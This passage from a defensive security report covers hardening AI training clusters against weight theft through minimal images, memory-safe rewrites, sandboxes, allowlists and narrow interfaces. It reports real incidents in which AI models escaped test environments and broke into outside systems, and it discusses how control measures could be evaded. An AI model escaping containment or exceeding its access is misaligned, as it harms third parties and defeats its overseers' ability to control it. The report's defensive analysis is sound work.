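Developers soon removed the unnecessary connection. Systemd's library now loads compression code only when needed. Some people worried that libselinux, a security library that many more programs use, would still load liblzma. Tokarev (2024) quotes Solar Designer, who checked a few systems and found that it didn't. Tokarev adds that the supposed dependency was apparently left over from an old packaging change. OpenSSH then added its own code for notifying systemd, according to its *Call for testing*. Ubuntu adopted this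 code, citing the lesson of xz in its Launchpad change log.

The backdoor probably worked only on systems that use glibc, and it relied on dynamic linking. But static linking doesn't protect against malicious libraries in general, because the linker copies in whatever code the library contains. The more reliable protection is to leave the library out, as OpenSSH's developers had done in their own version.

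### How many of the removed flaws could an attacker reach?

An outsider can exploit a vulnerability in a program's library only if the program calls the flawed function and the outsider can influence its input. After announcing GHOST, a buffer overflow in glibc, Qualys (2015) published a list of 23 programs and packages that call the affected functions, including OpenSSH and the web servers Apache and nginx. As far as Qualys could tell, an attacker couldn't trigger the overflow in any of them. A scanner would have reported the flaw on every machine that ran them with an old glibc.

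The glibc flaws of 2026 show the same gap between scan results and risk. One flaw rated critical in Kapelinski and colleagues' scan appeared in 18,086 images, about a third of the total. O'Donell (2026), in *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-04-20*, explains that it requires a program to read text in an unusual way, with a specific maximum length. Programs in the major Linux distributions don't appear to make notable use of that method. Another flaw, in 18,599 images, could reveal nearby memory, but the dangerous case can't happen with the standard Unicode encodings.

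Other advisories from the year concern similarly neglected functions. *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-04-28* (Zanella Netto, 2026) describes two flaws in `wordexp`, which expands text much as a command shell does. One had been there since glibc 2.0. *The GNU C Library security advisory update for 2026-08-27* (Poyarekar, 2026) describes a third flaw, credited to the security company AISLE and Red Hat, which requires an attacker to control an unusual option for opening files. Poyarekar says applications in common distributions don't use the option that way.

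These advisories can't rule out that some programs are affected, and O'Donell mentions custom software as a possible exception. A lab writes a lot of custom software, but it can search that code for the affected functions. If it finds none, it can usually treat the patch as less urgent.

The chance of a break-in depends on the flaws an attacker can use, so it can fall much less than the total count. Suppose an image has 400 known flaws, an outsider can use five of them, and an automated attacker has a 10 per cent chance of exploiting each of those five. Slimming the image removes 380 flaws, or 95 per cent of the total, but only one of the five. The chance of a break-in then falls from 41 to 34 per cent.

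Slimming container images reduces the number of known vulnerabilities by widely varying amounts. *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2020) slimmed five images by keeping only the files that the software needed, which removed more than 70 per cent of detected vulnerabilities from one image and less than 1 per cent from another. The number of vulnerabilities rose steadily with the number of packages, so slimming had little effect where it removed few packages. In machine learning containers, the reduction ranged from 66 to 99 per cent, according to *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022).

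Automatic slimming tools can also break software. Some record which files a container uses as it runs and delete the rest, so they may remove a file that the program needs only rarely. *The Cure is in the Cause* (2023) notes that existing tools fail on some containers and that their developers tested them on only a limited number.

Cutting unused code from within a program is harder still. Brown and colleagues tested ten tools that do this, including two they had built, on 20 C and C++ programs. For the more complex programs, only 22 per cent of attempts produced a version that passed basic checks. Across all the programs, 13 per cent of attempts produced a version that worked correctly and withstood testing. Most of the tools didn't significantly improve security by the researchers' measures.

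Brown and colleagues also object to counting removed CVEs as evidence of success. Patching a known flaw is usually simpler and less risky than removing the code, and some tools' counts included flaws in library functions that the program could never have called. Removing code helps against an unknown flaw only if the flaw is in the removed part, which nobody can check.

These criticisms apply less to leaving out whole packages. A lab that builds its checkpoint service on a distroless image doesn't have to alter any program's code, and tests usually reveal a missing file quickly. The lab also doesn't need to predict which unused program will turn out to have a flaw. That makes minimal images a sensible default for new services, even if removing each package improves security only a little.

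Minimal images can also stop some attacks on the service itself. Command injection, the most common weakness among recently exploited vulnerabilities, usually works through a shell, so most such attacks fail if the image has none. Developers who move a service to a distroless image also have to replace any code that depends on a shell, which prevents many injection flaws. Many of these flaws occur in firewalls and other appliances, which the lab usually can't repackage, so minimal images don't help there.

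### What an intruder would find missing

Docker, which sells minimal images, says in *Minimal or distroless images* that the lack of a shell and package manager limits what an attacker can do after breaking in. This is true of an attacker who depends on those tools, but one who already runs code inside the service can bring in other tools over the service's own network connection, unless something else prevents it, or build them, as the AI models that solved Zero Energy did.

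The missing tools also make an intruder easier to notice. Any shell that starts in an image built without one is suspicious, whereas a shell may start on a full Linux image for many innocent reasons. Any program other than the service is suspicious too, so an allowlist for such a container could contain a single file. Of the three ways to package the service, the static binary is the easiest to monitor with an allowlist, because it loads no libraries after it starts.

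A minimal image does not automatically limit the service's rights. In Kapelinski and colleagues' scan, 79 per cent of images set up no dedicated user, so their programs run as administrator within the container unless someone changes the settings. Programs in an empty image also run as administrator by default. The lab has to assign an ordinary user and give the service access only to the files it needs.

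Smaller programs also leave attackers less existing code to reuse. An attacker who is blocked from adding new code may be able to string together fragments of code already in memory. But the number of fragments is a poor guide to safety, because an attacker needs only a few suitable ones. *Is Less Really More?* (2019) describes 21 test cases in which cutting code out of common programs rearranged the remaining code into new fragments. These made up at least 35 per cent of the usable fragments left in each case, and more than half in 12 cases.

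Slimming an image or binary leaves the host kernel just as exposed unless the lab also restricts system calls. A static binary can make the same calls as a dynamic program, and an intruder who controls it can make other calls too. Confine, a tool described in *From Hypervisor to Container*, works out which calls a container's software needs and blocks the rest. It disabled at least 145 calls and blocked the routes to 51 CVEs. A small program with few libraries should need fewer calls, so slimming makes this kind of filter easier to write. The filter still has to allow the calls the service uses, and stronger separation requires a sandbox or virtual machine.

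Engineers lose the same tools as the intruder, so they can't open a shell in a distroless container to see why a service has failed. The start command may also need changing, because one common way of writing it relies on a shell, according to a copy of Google's instructions hosted by Ecosyste.ms. Engineers usually debug by attaching a temporary container that has the missing tools. An intruder with permission to attach one could do the same, so a lab should restrict and log its use.

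### Rebuilding after a patch

On a traditional server, programs share one copy of glibc, so an administrator can fix a glibc bug in all of them by updating the package and restarting them. If the programs are static, someone has to rebuild each one. This is the usual argument against static binaries, and it matters most when the lab doesn't have the source code and must wait for a vendor.

For static programs that are hard to rebuild, Felker's advisory on the Korean encoding suggests overwriting the encoding's name in the binary so that the program can't find the flawed converter. The program then can't read Korean text in that encoding. Distributions can also be slow to patch musl. Debian's *CVE-2025-26519* lists the musl packages in two older releases as still vulnerable.

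Containers remove much of the advantage of shared libraries. Each image has its own copy of glibc, so a lab with 200 dynamic services has to replace up to 200 images after a glibc fix, though images built on the same base can share the corrected files. With static binaries, the lab also has to recompile and test up to 200 programs, which it can do quickly with an automated build system. Under the SL5 draft standard, each rebuilt program would also need testing and a new signature before it could run in a weight enclave.

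Minimal images make up for some of this by needing fewer patches. The most common vulnerable packages in Kapelinski and colleagues' scan included the archive tool tar, the basic command-line tools, systemd and the shell bash. The checkpoint service needs none of them, so if the lab leaves them out, it can ignore their security advisories and concentrate on the few that affect the service.

Slimmed images still need updates. In the study of scientific images, updating packages reduced vulnerabilities more consistently than slimming did. Kapelinski and colleagues found a median of 414 findings in images updated within a year and 1,085 in older ones. An old distroless image can have fewer known flaws than a new full one and still be easier to break into if one of its flaws is in the library that reads network traffic.

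Distributions also take time to publish fixes. Glibc's developers date the public disclosure of the two `wordexp` flaws to 22 June and 14 July 2026, and Ubuntu's September update fixed them 78 and 56 days later. Few programs use that function, so the delay probably did little harm. Such a delay would be far too long for a flaw that outsiders can reach, because AI agents can turn some patches into exploits within hours.

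A lab that builds its own static binaries can apply a fix as soon as glibc's or musl's developers publish it, but it needs to know which programs contain the affected code. Scanners don't reliably detect this, so the build system should record every library and version that goes into each binary. The lab can then find the affected programs and rebuild the ones facing the network first.

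## Which parts of a training cluster can be rewritten or stripped down?

A lab can reduce a small service it wrote itself to one file, but most of the software on a training cluster comes from other people. How much the lab can change depends on who controls the code and how close the code is to the GPUs. Inference servers are the best candidates for a rewrite, because they process outsiders' requests and the popular ones have public source code. The lab mostly has to wait for Nvidia and the server makers to fix their own code that runs close to the hardware.

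The table covers a typical Linux cluster with Nvidia GPUs, from the programs that researchers write down to the firmware.

| Component | Who controls the code | Main languages | What a lab can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research code | The lab | Python | Rewrite or slim any of it, though it changes daily |
| PyTorch | An open-source project | Python on top of C++ and CUDA | Slim it and rewrite small, exposed parts |
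| Inference servers (vLLM, SGLang, Triton) | Open-source projects and Nvidia | Python, C++ and CUDA | Rewrite the part that reads requests |
| Job schedulers (Kubernetes, Slurm, Ray) | Open-source projects | Go (Kubernetes), C (Slurm), C++ and Python (Ray) | Pick one and switch off unused features |
| Container runtime | Open-source projects, and Nvidia for the GPU part | Mostly Go | Slim or replace it, but wait for Nvidia's part |
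| Linux kernel | An open-source project | C, with a little Rust | Leave out unused drivers and features |
| GPU driver and libraries | Nvidia | C, C++ and CUDA | Delete unused library code, otherwise wait |
| Network and storage software | Equipment makers and open-source projects | Mostly C and C++ | Rewrite small services, wait for firmware |
| Server firmware and management controllers | Server makers and their suppliers | Mostly C and C++ | Wait, or buy servers with open-source firmware |

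Google designs its own AI chips, so it controls more of the lower rows than a lab that buys Nvidia's. Any lab can make its own version of open-source code, but it then has to carry over every later fix, as with the curl rewrites.

### Python and the inference servers

Python is already memory-safe, so translating a lab's research scripts into Rust would remove few memory errors. The risk is in the compiled libraries that the scripts call. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) describes Python as the front end of PyTorch and TensorFlow, with the core written in C++ and CUDA for speed. Compiled libraries make up 93 per cent of PyTorch's size and 75 per cent of TensorFlow's.

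Python programs often use a format called pickle to save objects or send them to each other, and loading a pickle can run code that the sender put in it (unsafe deserialization). Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes inference servers that loaded pickles from network connections without checking who had sent them. An attacker who could reach such a connection could run code on the GPU cluster and copy data from the model.

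Oligo first found the mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max server. Developers had copied code between projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". A lab that runs two different inference servers to avoid a shared flaw may therefore still have the same flaw in both.

The repairs were small compared with a rewrite. Meta and Modular switched to formats that carry data without running code, and Nvidia added a cryptographic check on the sender. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete.

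In November 2026, attackers used a flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, which runs models for customers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), they took over one inference server and then moved to internal systems, where they downloaded the account details of about 100 users. They also got the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. NEAR AI doesn't describe the type of flaw, so it may not involve pickle.

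The attackers could also read customers' requests on that server, including requests in a "confidential" mode. That mode uses confidential computing, in which the processor protects a program's memory from the machine's owner and operating system. It did not stop this attack because the flaw was in the protected program itself. A lab that relied on confidential computing to protect its weights would be vulnerable in the same way, since the inference server needs the weights in usable form.

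Nvidia's Triton server had memory errors as well as logic bugs. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws that the security company reported in May 2025. An attacker who could reach the server could combine them to take it over without a password and steal its models. One flaw was an error message that revealed internal information, and the other two were memory errors. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a write past the end of a buffer, and a second Zero Day Initiative advisory describes a read past the end of a data structure.

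Rust would probably have prevented the two memory errors. A faithful translation would still have included the revealing error message, and it would still have failed to check which areas of memory a client may use, a gap Wiz also found. Nvidia fixed all three flaws in August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported them.

A new employee at the security firm Trail of Bits found two more memory errors in Triton. *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) explains that automated tools flagged the suspicious code, but a person had to work out how an attacker could reach it. The firm demonstrated only a crash, though it considers full control realistic. AI systems can now do much of the work of finding a route to flagged code, so a lab should expect attackers to follow up warnings that human researchers used to leave alone.

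A lab could rewrite the part of an inference server that receives requests without touching the GPU code. The new code would read and check each request, then pass on only the numbers the model needs. Google used the same reasoning when it chose to replace Chromium's parsers first. The GPU code would still be in C++ and CUDA, but attackers would have much less influence over its input.

Attackers also target other programs around the model. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to different models, in which the attackers collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks on MLflow, which researchers use to track experiments. A logic bug let outsiders make the MLflow server send requests to internal systems and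 return secrets. Both programs are written mostly in Python, and a lab can do without them or build something much smaller.

### Schedulers and the container runtime

Ray is designed to run any job submitted to its job interface without requiring a password. Its developers intend it for closely controlled networks and say that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". They dispute that this design is a vulnerability, so no update changes it.

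Many users put Ray on the open internet. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand when Oligo found the first attacks. Some were decoys, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to start their software on every machine in a cluster. They searched for cloud credentials and mined cryptocurrency on GPUs, limiting their processor use to about 60 per cent to avoid attention. An AI model had apparently written some of their code.

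Ray would still run an attacker's jobs if it were rewritten in Rust. A password, a closed network, or a scheduler that checks each user's permissions would help prevent this.

A closed network may not be enough to protect Ray. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes a second flaw, which could let an attacker take control of a developer's machine if the developer visited a malicious website while running Ray. Ray was supposed to reject requests from web browsers, but its check missed some of them. The attack could also reach other Ray servers near the developer's machine on the network. In August 2026, nine months after the flaw became public, attackers were using it, and CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix it.

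The container runtime has a different weak point, the Nvidia toolkit that gives containers access to the host's GPUs. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container image take full control of the host. On machines that several customers share, the attacker could then have stolen the other customers' models. The attacker only needed someone to run the image, and didn't need to reach the machine over the internet.

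The toolkit is written in Go, and GitLab lists the flaw in its database of vulnerable Go packages. Go's memory safety didn't prevent the flaw, because the cause was a misconfiguration. The toolkit's privileged part accepted settings from the untrusted image, and those settings could make it load a shared library supplied by the attacker. A fully static program doesn't load shared libraries this way, so this is one of the few public cases in which static linking would probably have stopped the attack. A minimal image would not have helped, because the attacker chose its contents.

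Nvidia told customers who couldn't update immediately to switch off the optional feature that contained the flaw. A lab can reduce the risk further by running only images it has built and signed. Wiz recommends always adding a stronger barrier than containers, such as a virtual machine.

### The kernel, the GPU driver and the network

A lab can build the Linux kernel without most of its 30 million lines of code, although rewriting the whole kernel on its own would be impractical. Linux supports thousands of devices and dozens of file systems and network protocols. A training machine needs very few of these, so leaving out the rest is one of the easiest ways to reduce its attack surface.

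The GPU driver has to stay. Nvidia publishes the source code of the part that runs inside the Linux kernel, so a lab can inspect and patch it. Much of the rest of Nvidia's software is closed, including cuDNN and cuBLAS, two libraries that nearly every AI model uses. Zhang and Ali-Eldin note that nobody outside Nvidia can analyse these libraries' source code. Without that code, a lab also can't translate them into Rust or rebuild them with hardening.

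Keeping the source closed gives limited protection against automated attackers. Mythos Preview wrote its Windows exploits from compiled programs, without the source code. An attacker with a similar model could search Nvidia's libraries for vulnerabilities, and so could a lab, but only Nvidia could repair them properly. A large customer can ask Nvidia for early fixes and a say in which parts it rewrites first.

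Network cards, switches and storage devices run their makers' firmware, which a lab has less freedom to change than the services it builds on top. For example, the program that tells other programs where to find a checkpoint is small enough to rewrite and review in full.

### Controllers beneath the operating system

Most servers contain a second, small computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* warns that BMC firmware runs outside the main operating system's control and has full access to the machine's resources. Changes to a lab's containers, programs or kernel don't make the BMC safer.

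In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, that let an attacker log in remotely without valid credentials. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* labels it an authentication bypass by spoofing, which is a logic bug. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that June, and Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

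More problems came to light in 2026:

- In July, Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reported that researchers had found more than 36,000 BMCs on the open internet with a flaw that had been known for 13 years.
- In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives its count of exposed controllers as 86,000.
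- In September, runZero disclosed flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. According to todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, attackers could bypass its login and raise their privileges.

Because OpenBMC's code is public, a lab can search it for flaws and fix them without waiting for a vendor, as it would have to with a closed product. Public code can still be unsafe, as OpenBMC's own flaws show. Whichever firmware it uses, a lab can put the baseboard management controllers on a separate network that ordinary jobs can't reach.

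The firmware that starts the main processor can have memory errors. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reports that an exploit for a buffer overflow in this firmware is circulating and targets servers and data centres. Memory-safe firmware would help, but manufacturers would have to write it or let customers install their own.

### How many of these flaws were memory errors?

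Fifteen of the flaws above belong to a publicly known class and affect a specific product or type of firmware. The count excludes the break-ins at NEAR AI and through LiteLLM, as well as the BMC flaws of 2026, because the class of flaw is unclear.

| Software | Flaws | Class | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | 4 | Memory error | Crash the server or help take it over |
| Triton | 1 | Information leak | Help take over the server and steal models |
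| Llama Stack, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, Max | 4 | Unsafe deserialization | Run code on the cluster |
| Ray | 1 | Missing login, by design | Run jobs on every machine in the cluster |
| Ray | 1 | Faulty check on requests | Run code on a developer's machine |
| Nvidia's container toolkit | 1 | Misconfiguration | Control the host and steal models |
| MLflow | 1 | Request forgery | Steal credentials |
| MegaRAC | 1 | Login bypass | Control the server from beneath the operating system |
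| Server start-up firmware | 1 | Memory error | Hijack the server |

Five of the 15 were memory errors, four were unsafe deserialization and six were other logic or configuration flaws. The share of memory errors, one third, is close to their share among exploited flaws in general, but the sample is tiny and consists of cases that attracted attention. The four deserialization flaws are also one mistake that spread between projects, and counting them once raises the share of memory errors to five in 12.

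Attackers are known to have used four of the 15 flaws: the two in Ray, the one in MLflow and the one in MegaRAC. None was a memory error. Attackers have had little reason to write difficult memory exploits for AI software while a quarter of a million servers would run any job they submitted. A well-run lab has presumably closed these easy routes, so its attackers are more likely to need the memory errors in Triton or the kernel.

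Rewriting the affected programs in Rust would probably have prevented the five memory errors. Static linking might have stopped the container attack. Leaving programs out would have been simplest, since a cluster without Ray and MLflow avoids three of the four flaws that attackers used.

### What researchers removed from machine learning software

Machine learning images are much larger than ordinary ones, so they seem to be obvious candidates for stripping down. Two studies measured how much of an image a given task needs.

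*Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* examined 15 containers that trained, tuned or served models with PyTorch or TensorFlow. The containers ranged from 4.5 to 15.1 gigabytes. Deleting the files that each task didn't open shrank them by 36 to 80 per cent, and by more than half in 13 of the 15.

Slimming removed far more minor flaws than serious ones, as the totals for all 15 containers show:

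| Severity | Known flaws before | Known flaws after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| All levels | 19,977 | 4,713 | 76% |

Several containers started from the same image, so these totals count some flaws more than once, but the pattern also holds in single containers. Slimming the standard TensorFlow image for one training task cut its flaws from 1,612 to 425 but removed only one of the 13 critical ones. The other 12 were in files that the task had opened.

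Some of the removed flaws never endangered the container. In an image for serving models with TensorFlow, 462 of the 887 reported flaws came from one package of Linux kernel header files. Programmers need these files to compile software, but a container runs on the host's kernel.

The machine learning packages took up 53 to 97 per cent of the space in the containers but accounted for few of the reported flaws. One version of PyTorch had a single known CVE. According to the study, this could mean that such packages are more secure or that fewer people have examined them. The later discoveries of flaws in inference servers suggest the second explanation. PyTorch was also growing by about 400,000 lines a year, and that new code could contain more flaws.

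The slimming tools also broke some containers. DockerSlim deleted GPU libraries that the containers needed because it didn't detect that the program loaded them at runtime. Cimplifier missed some of the files that complicated tasks open, so the researchers had to modify it. After that, the three tasks they checked reached the same accuracy as before slimming, in about the same time. The slimmed containers were up to 3.7 times faster to download and start.

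Deleting whole files doesn't shrink the largest libraries, because a task usually needs some part of each. Zhang and Ali-Eldin therefore built Negativa-ML, a tool that edits the library files themselves. It records which functions a task uses on the CPU and the GPU, then overwrites the rest with zeros. They tested it on ten tasks with PyTorch, TensorFlow and two frameworks for running language models.

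The tool shrank the libraries by 40 to 55 per cent. In the PyTorch tasks, it removed 93 per cent of the CPU functions and at least 97 per cent of the blocks of GPU code. The tasks gave essentially identical outputs afterwards and used less memory.

Zhang and Ali-Eldin didn't measure vulnerabilities, and much of the code they removed probably had little to do with security. Between 80 and 89 per cent of the deleted GPU blocks were for other models of GPU. One PyTorch library had code for six generations of chips. A machine loads only the blocks that match its own chip, so deleting the rest saves space but barely reduces the attack surface. The unused functions on the main processor matter more, because an unusual request might reach one of them.

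Unusual requests are also the method's main weakness. The researchers checked each slimmed library by rerunning the same task, which can't reveal a missing function that only a rare input needs. A rarely used function may be there to reject bad data, so a lab should test a slimmed library with malformed inputs as well as normal ones, and preferably have it stop with an error whenever a function is missing.

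A library slimmed for one task may also fail at the next. Only 12 per cent of the GPU routines that PyTorch used to train an image model or a language model were common to both. For CPU functions, the overlap was 89 per cent. A lab could probably slim PyTorch's CPU code once for many tasks, but it would need a new version of the GPU code for each kind of model. Each slimming run took between six minutes and five hours, which would hardly affect a company that serves one model for months but would slow down a researcher who changes the model every day.

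### Apple's stripped-down inference system

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, its inference system for requests too demanding for a user's phone or computer, on the principle of leaving things out. The system opened in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips. VentureBeat's *Apple's PCC an ambitious attempt at AI privacy revolution* describes its operating system as a stripped-down subset of the ones on iPhones and Macs.

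Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no remote shell or interactive debugging tools. Apple explains, in a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), that such open-ended access would give attackers a broad attack surface. The servers also load only code with an approved signature, so an intruder or employee can't simply add the missing tools. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires the system to keep nothing about a request after answering it, even in logs.

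Apple could do this partly because it makes the chips, the operating system and the application. In 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors, which is much closer to the hardware that AI labs use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several protections for the new version:

- A separate process does the first reading of each request's network data, so a flaw there exposes less of the system.
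- The shared inference software restarts after a short time, which can remove an intruder who has got into it.
- Cryptographic keys stay in another virtual machine that receives no outside input.
- Apple publishes all the program files for outsiders to inspect, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It treats everything from the firmware to the application as software that must be trustworthy. NEAR AI drew the same lesson from its break-in some months later. Apple's system still depends on Nvidia's GPU code, and Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

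Apple says its design is meant to protect users' data. A design like this should also help protect model weights, since an intruder would find few tools and could not keep access for long. Nobody has published a test of it against attacks by a leading AI system. Such a test would be possible, because Apple gives outside researchers access to servers in a special research mode and pays for flaws they find.

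### Why training and research are harder to strip down

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that training retains data by its nature, so it probably can't run on a stateless system, which keeps no data after each request. A training run also lasts weeks and has to save checkpoints, so restarting the software every few minutes would waste a great deal of expensive computing time.

Engineers also need to investigate why training runs fail. The cause may be a faulty GPU, a slow network link or a mistake in the mathematics, and finding it often means looking inside a running program. Without a shell or debugger, engineers would have to build every measurement they might want into the software beforehand. Apple does something like this for its inference servers, but those servers do one well-understood job.

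Research software is even harder to strip down because nobody knows in advance what researchers will need. They try new packages and write new GPU routines, and those who study a model's internals have to read its weights and intermediate results directly. Requiring a review and a signature for every script would greatly slow much of this work. AI agents that run experiments would make the problem worse because they write code faster than people can review it.

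The software for a large training run is easier to strip down than research software because it can stay nearly the same for weeks. A lab can build one image for the run, remove everything the run doesn't use and sign the result. The lab can keep frequently changing research code on other machines that hold only smaller models or none of the valuable weights. This resembles the SL5 draft's split between weight enclaves and the rest of the network. The drawback is that researchers who need to work with the largest models would have to send approved jobs to the enclave and wait for the results.

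### What companies have said about their own systems

Apple describes its operating system and the tools missing from it in unusual detail. Google's and Meta's statements about their use of memory-safe languages are company-wide, and Anthropic converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to Rust. None of this shows which languages the companies use in their training clusters.

Oligo cites SGLang's own project page, which lists xAI, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among the software's adopters. The list doesn't show whether any of them uses SGLang for its most valuable models, or how much they have changed it.

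NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and settings of its confidential inference system so that customers can verify what is running. Publishing these details didn't prevent the break-in, and it shows attackers which version of each component to study, but it also lets customers check that the company has installed a fix. A frontier lab may reasonably keep such a list private, but it could still have outside auditors confirm which programs stand between the public and the weights, what languages they are written in and how quickly the lab patches them.

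## What protects the weights once an attacker is running code inside?

A lab has to wait for other companies to fix its GPU drivers and much of its firmware, so it should expect an attacker to get code running on its cluster sooner or later. An attacker who controls the job scheduler or a researcher's account still has to reach the weights, but one inside the program that computes a model's answers already has a usable copy in memory and only has to get it out of the lab.

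Several controls can still prevent the theft. Each depends on other software or hardware, which the attacker can try to break instead.

| Control | What it does | What it depends on | Where smaller or memory-safe code helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Restricts a program's files, connections and system calls | The kernel and the sandbox's settings | A small program needs fewer system calls, so the rules can be stricter |
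| Virtual machine | Gives a program its own kernel | The virtual machine monitor, processor and firmware | The monitor |
| Allowlisting and signed code | Stops unapproved programs from starting | The checking software, the signing keys and the reviewers | A short list of programs is easier to review |
| Narrow interface to the weights | Answers requests without handing over the weights | The interface's own code, and the absence of other routes | The interface |
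| Confidential computing | Hides a program's memory from the rest of the machine | The chip, its firmware and the protected program | The protected program |
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes copying slow | The limiting device, and the absence of other ways out | Hardly at all, if the limit is a slow cable |

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

The kernel enforces a sandbox's rules by checking each request a program makes and refusing those the rules don't allow. An attacker can escape by exploiting a flaw in the kernel or a rule that allows too much.

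An attacker who takes over the kernel in a virtual machine is still confined, because the virtual machine monitor controls which memory and devices that kernel can reach. A monitor can be far smaller than Linux, so a lab can review it more thoroughly or choose one written in Rust. Unsafe code in a Rust monitor may still contain memory errors. If the virtual machine uses a GPU directly, its isolation also depends on the GPU's firmware.

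AI systems have already broken out of isolated environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that several OpenAI models used a zero-day to escape a test environment, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July 2026. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems.

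Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Claude's internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment and describes the incidents as partly a failure of operational security. Claude didn't need a zero-day to get online, and rewriting the environment in Rust would not have fixed the misconfiguration.

Labs can test for such mistakes. At SL4, RAND wants labs to place a program beside the weights and have it repeatedly try to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the isolation is flawed. Human testers should also start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out.

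A simpler precaution is to keep other programs off the machine. RAND says that, from SL3 upwards, devices storing weights or their encryption keys should not run less secure applications or share hardware with other organisations. An intruder who escapes from a sandbox on another machine then still has to cross the network to reach the weights or keys.

### Allowlisting and signed code

Allowlisting software checks each program before it starts. It compares the file's fingerprint with a list of approved ones or verifies a cryptographic signature, and blocks any program that fails the check. This prevents an intruder from simply installing new tools.

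An allowlist doesn't prevent an intruder from misusing a program already on the list. RAND counts such attacks as running unauthorised code, even though they may add no new code to the system. Python is a particular problem on a training cluster, because approving the Python interpreter approves every script it can run, unless the lab also checks scripts. An allowlist therefore protects a service made of one static binary much better than it protects a research machine.

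The SL5 draft standard extends signing to the small programs that run on AI chips, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could still leak data by combining operations that are each harmless and approved. They describe two possible remedies. The chip's firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the lab could merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it can't leak data, alone or in combination with others. The lab can merge operations without a chip maker's help, but this may make its software more complicated.

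Signatures also depend on the people who grant them. RAND requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code at SL3. At SL4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the weight interface takes effect, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't push a change through overnight. The wait also delays urgent patches, and AI systems can turn some patches into exploits in less than a day. An interface that uses little outside code will seldom need an urgent patch, which is another reason to keep it small.

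To catch changes that get past these checks, RAND recommends that labs keep a read-only reference copy of all software relevant to the weights' security and compare it often with what is running. A mismatch may come from an intruder or an honest mistake, and a smaller software image makes it easier to tell which.

A valid signature shows that somebody approved a program, but the program may still contain a memory error or a logic bug. SLSA, the build standard that RAND recommends at SL4, helps establish how a program was built, but it doesn't cover the packages the program depends on or detect malicious source code.

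### Interfaces that answer questions without handing over the weights

RAND describes three kinds of interface that would let staff use a model at SL3 without being able to copy it easily:

- The lab allows only functions that its security team has reviewed. Customers send text and receive text. Researchers who fine-tune the model can send numbers into it and get back the results of its last layer, or send in error signals (gradients) and get back the corresponding signals for their inputs.
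- Researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server releases very little data.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated network in a guarded room, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

Reviewers have to look for functions that leak weights indirectly. For example, a researcher might ask for a function that lets them choose the formula for scoring the model's output and shows them only the score. RAND warns that an engineer could easily use such a function to extract the weights, so reviewers need to understand the mathematics as well as the code.

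RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code behind an output limit, up to 50 use the isolated network, and up to 20 copy the weights. Some of its experts thought that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces make the disagreement less important, because a person who can query the model but can't copy its weights is much less dangerous.

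A narrow interface also limits an intruder who has stolen a researcher's login, since the intruder can do only what the researcher could. This protection fails if the intruder finds an unguarded copy of the weights or takes over the interface program, which can read the weights. That program is small, handles requests from many people and controls access to the weights, so it is probably the best program in the cluster to rewrite in a memory-safe language. At SL4, RAND also wants external requests to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code.

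### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the processor keeps a program's memory in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware can also sign a statement of which code it has loaded, which is called attestation. Another machine can check this statement before sending any secrets.

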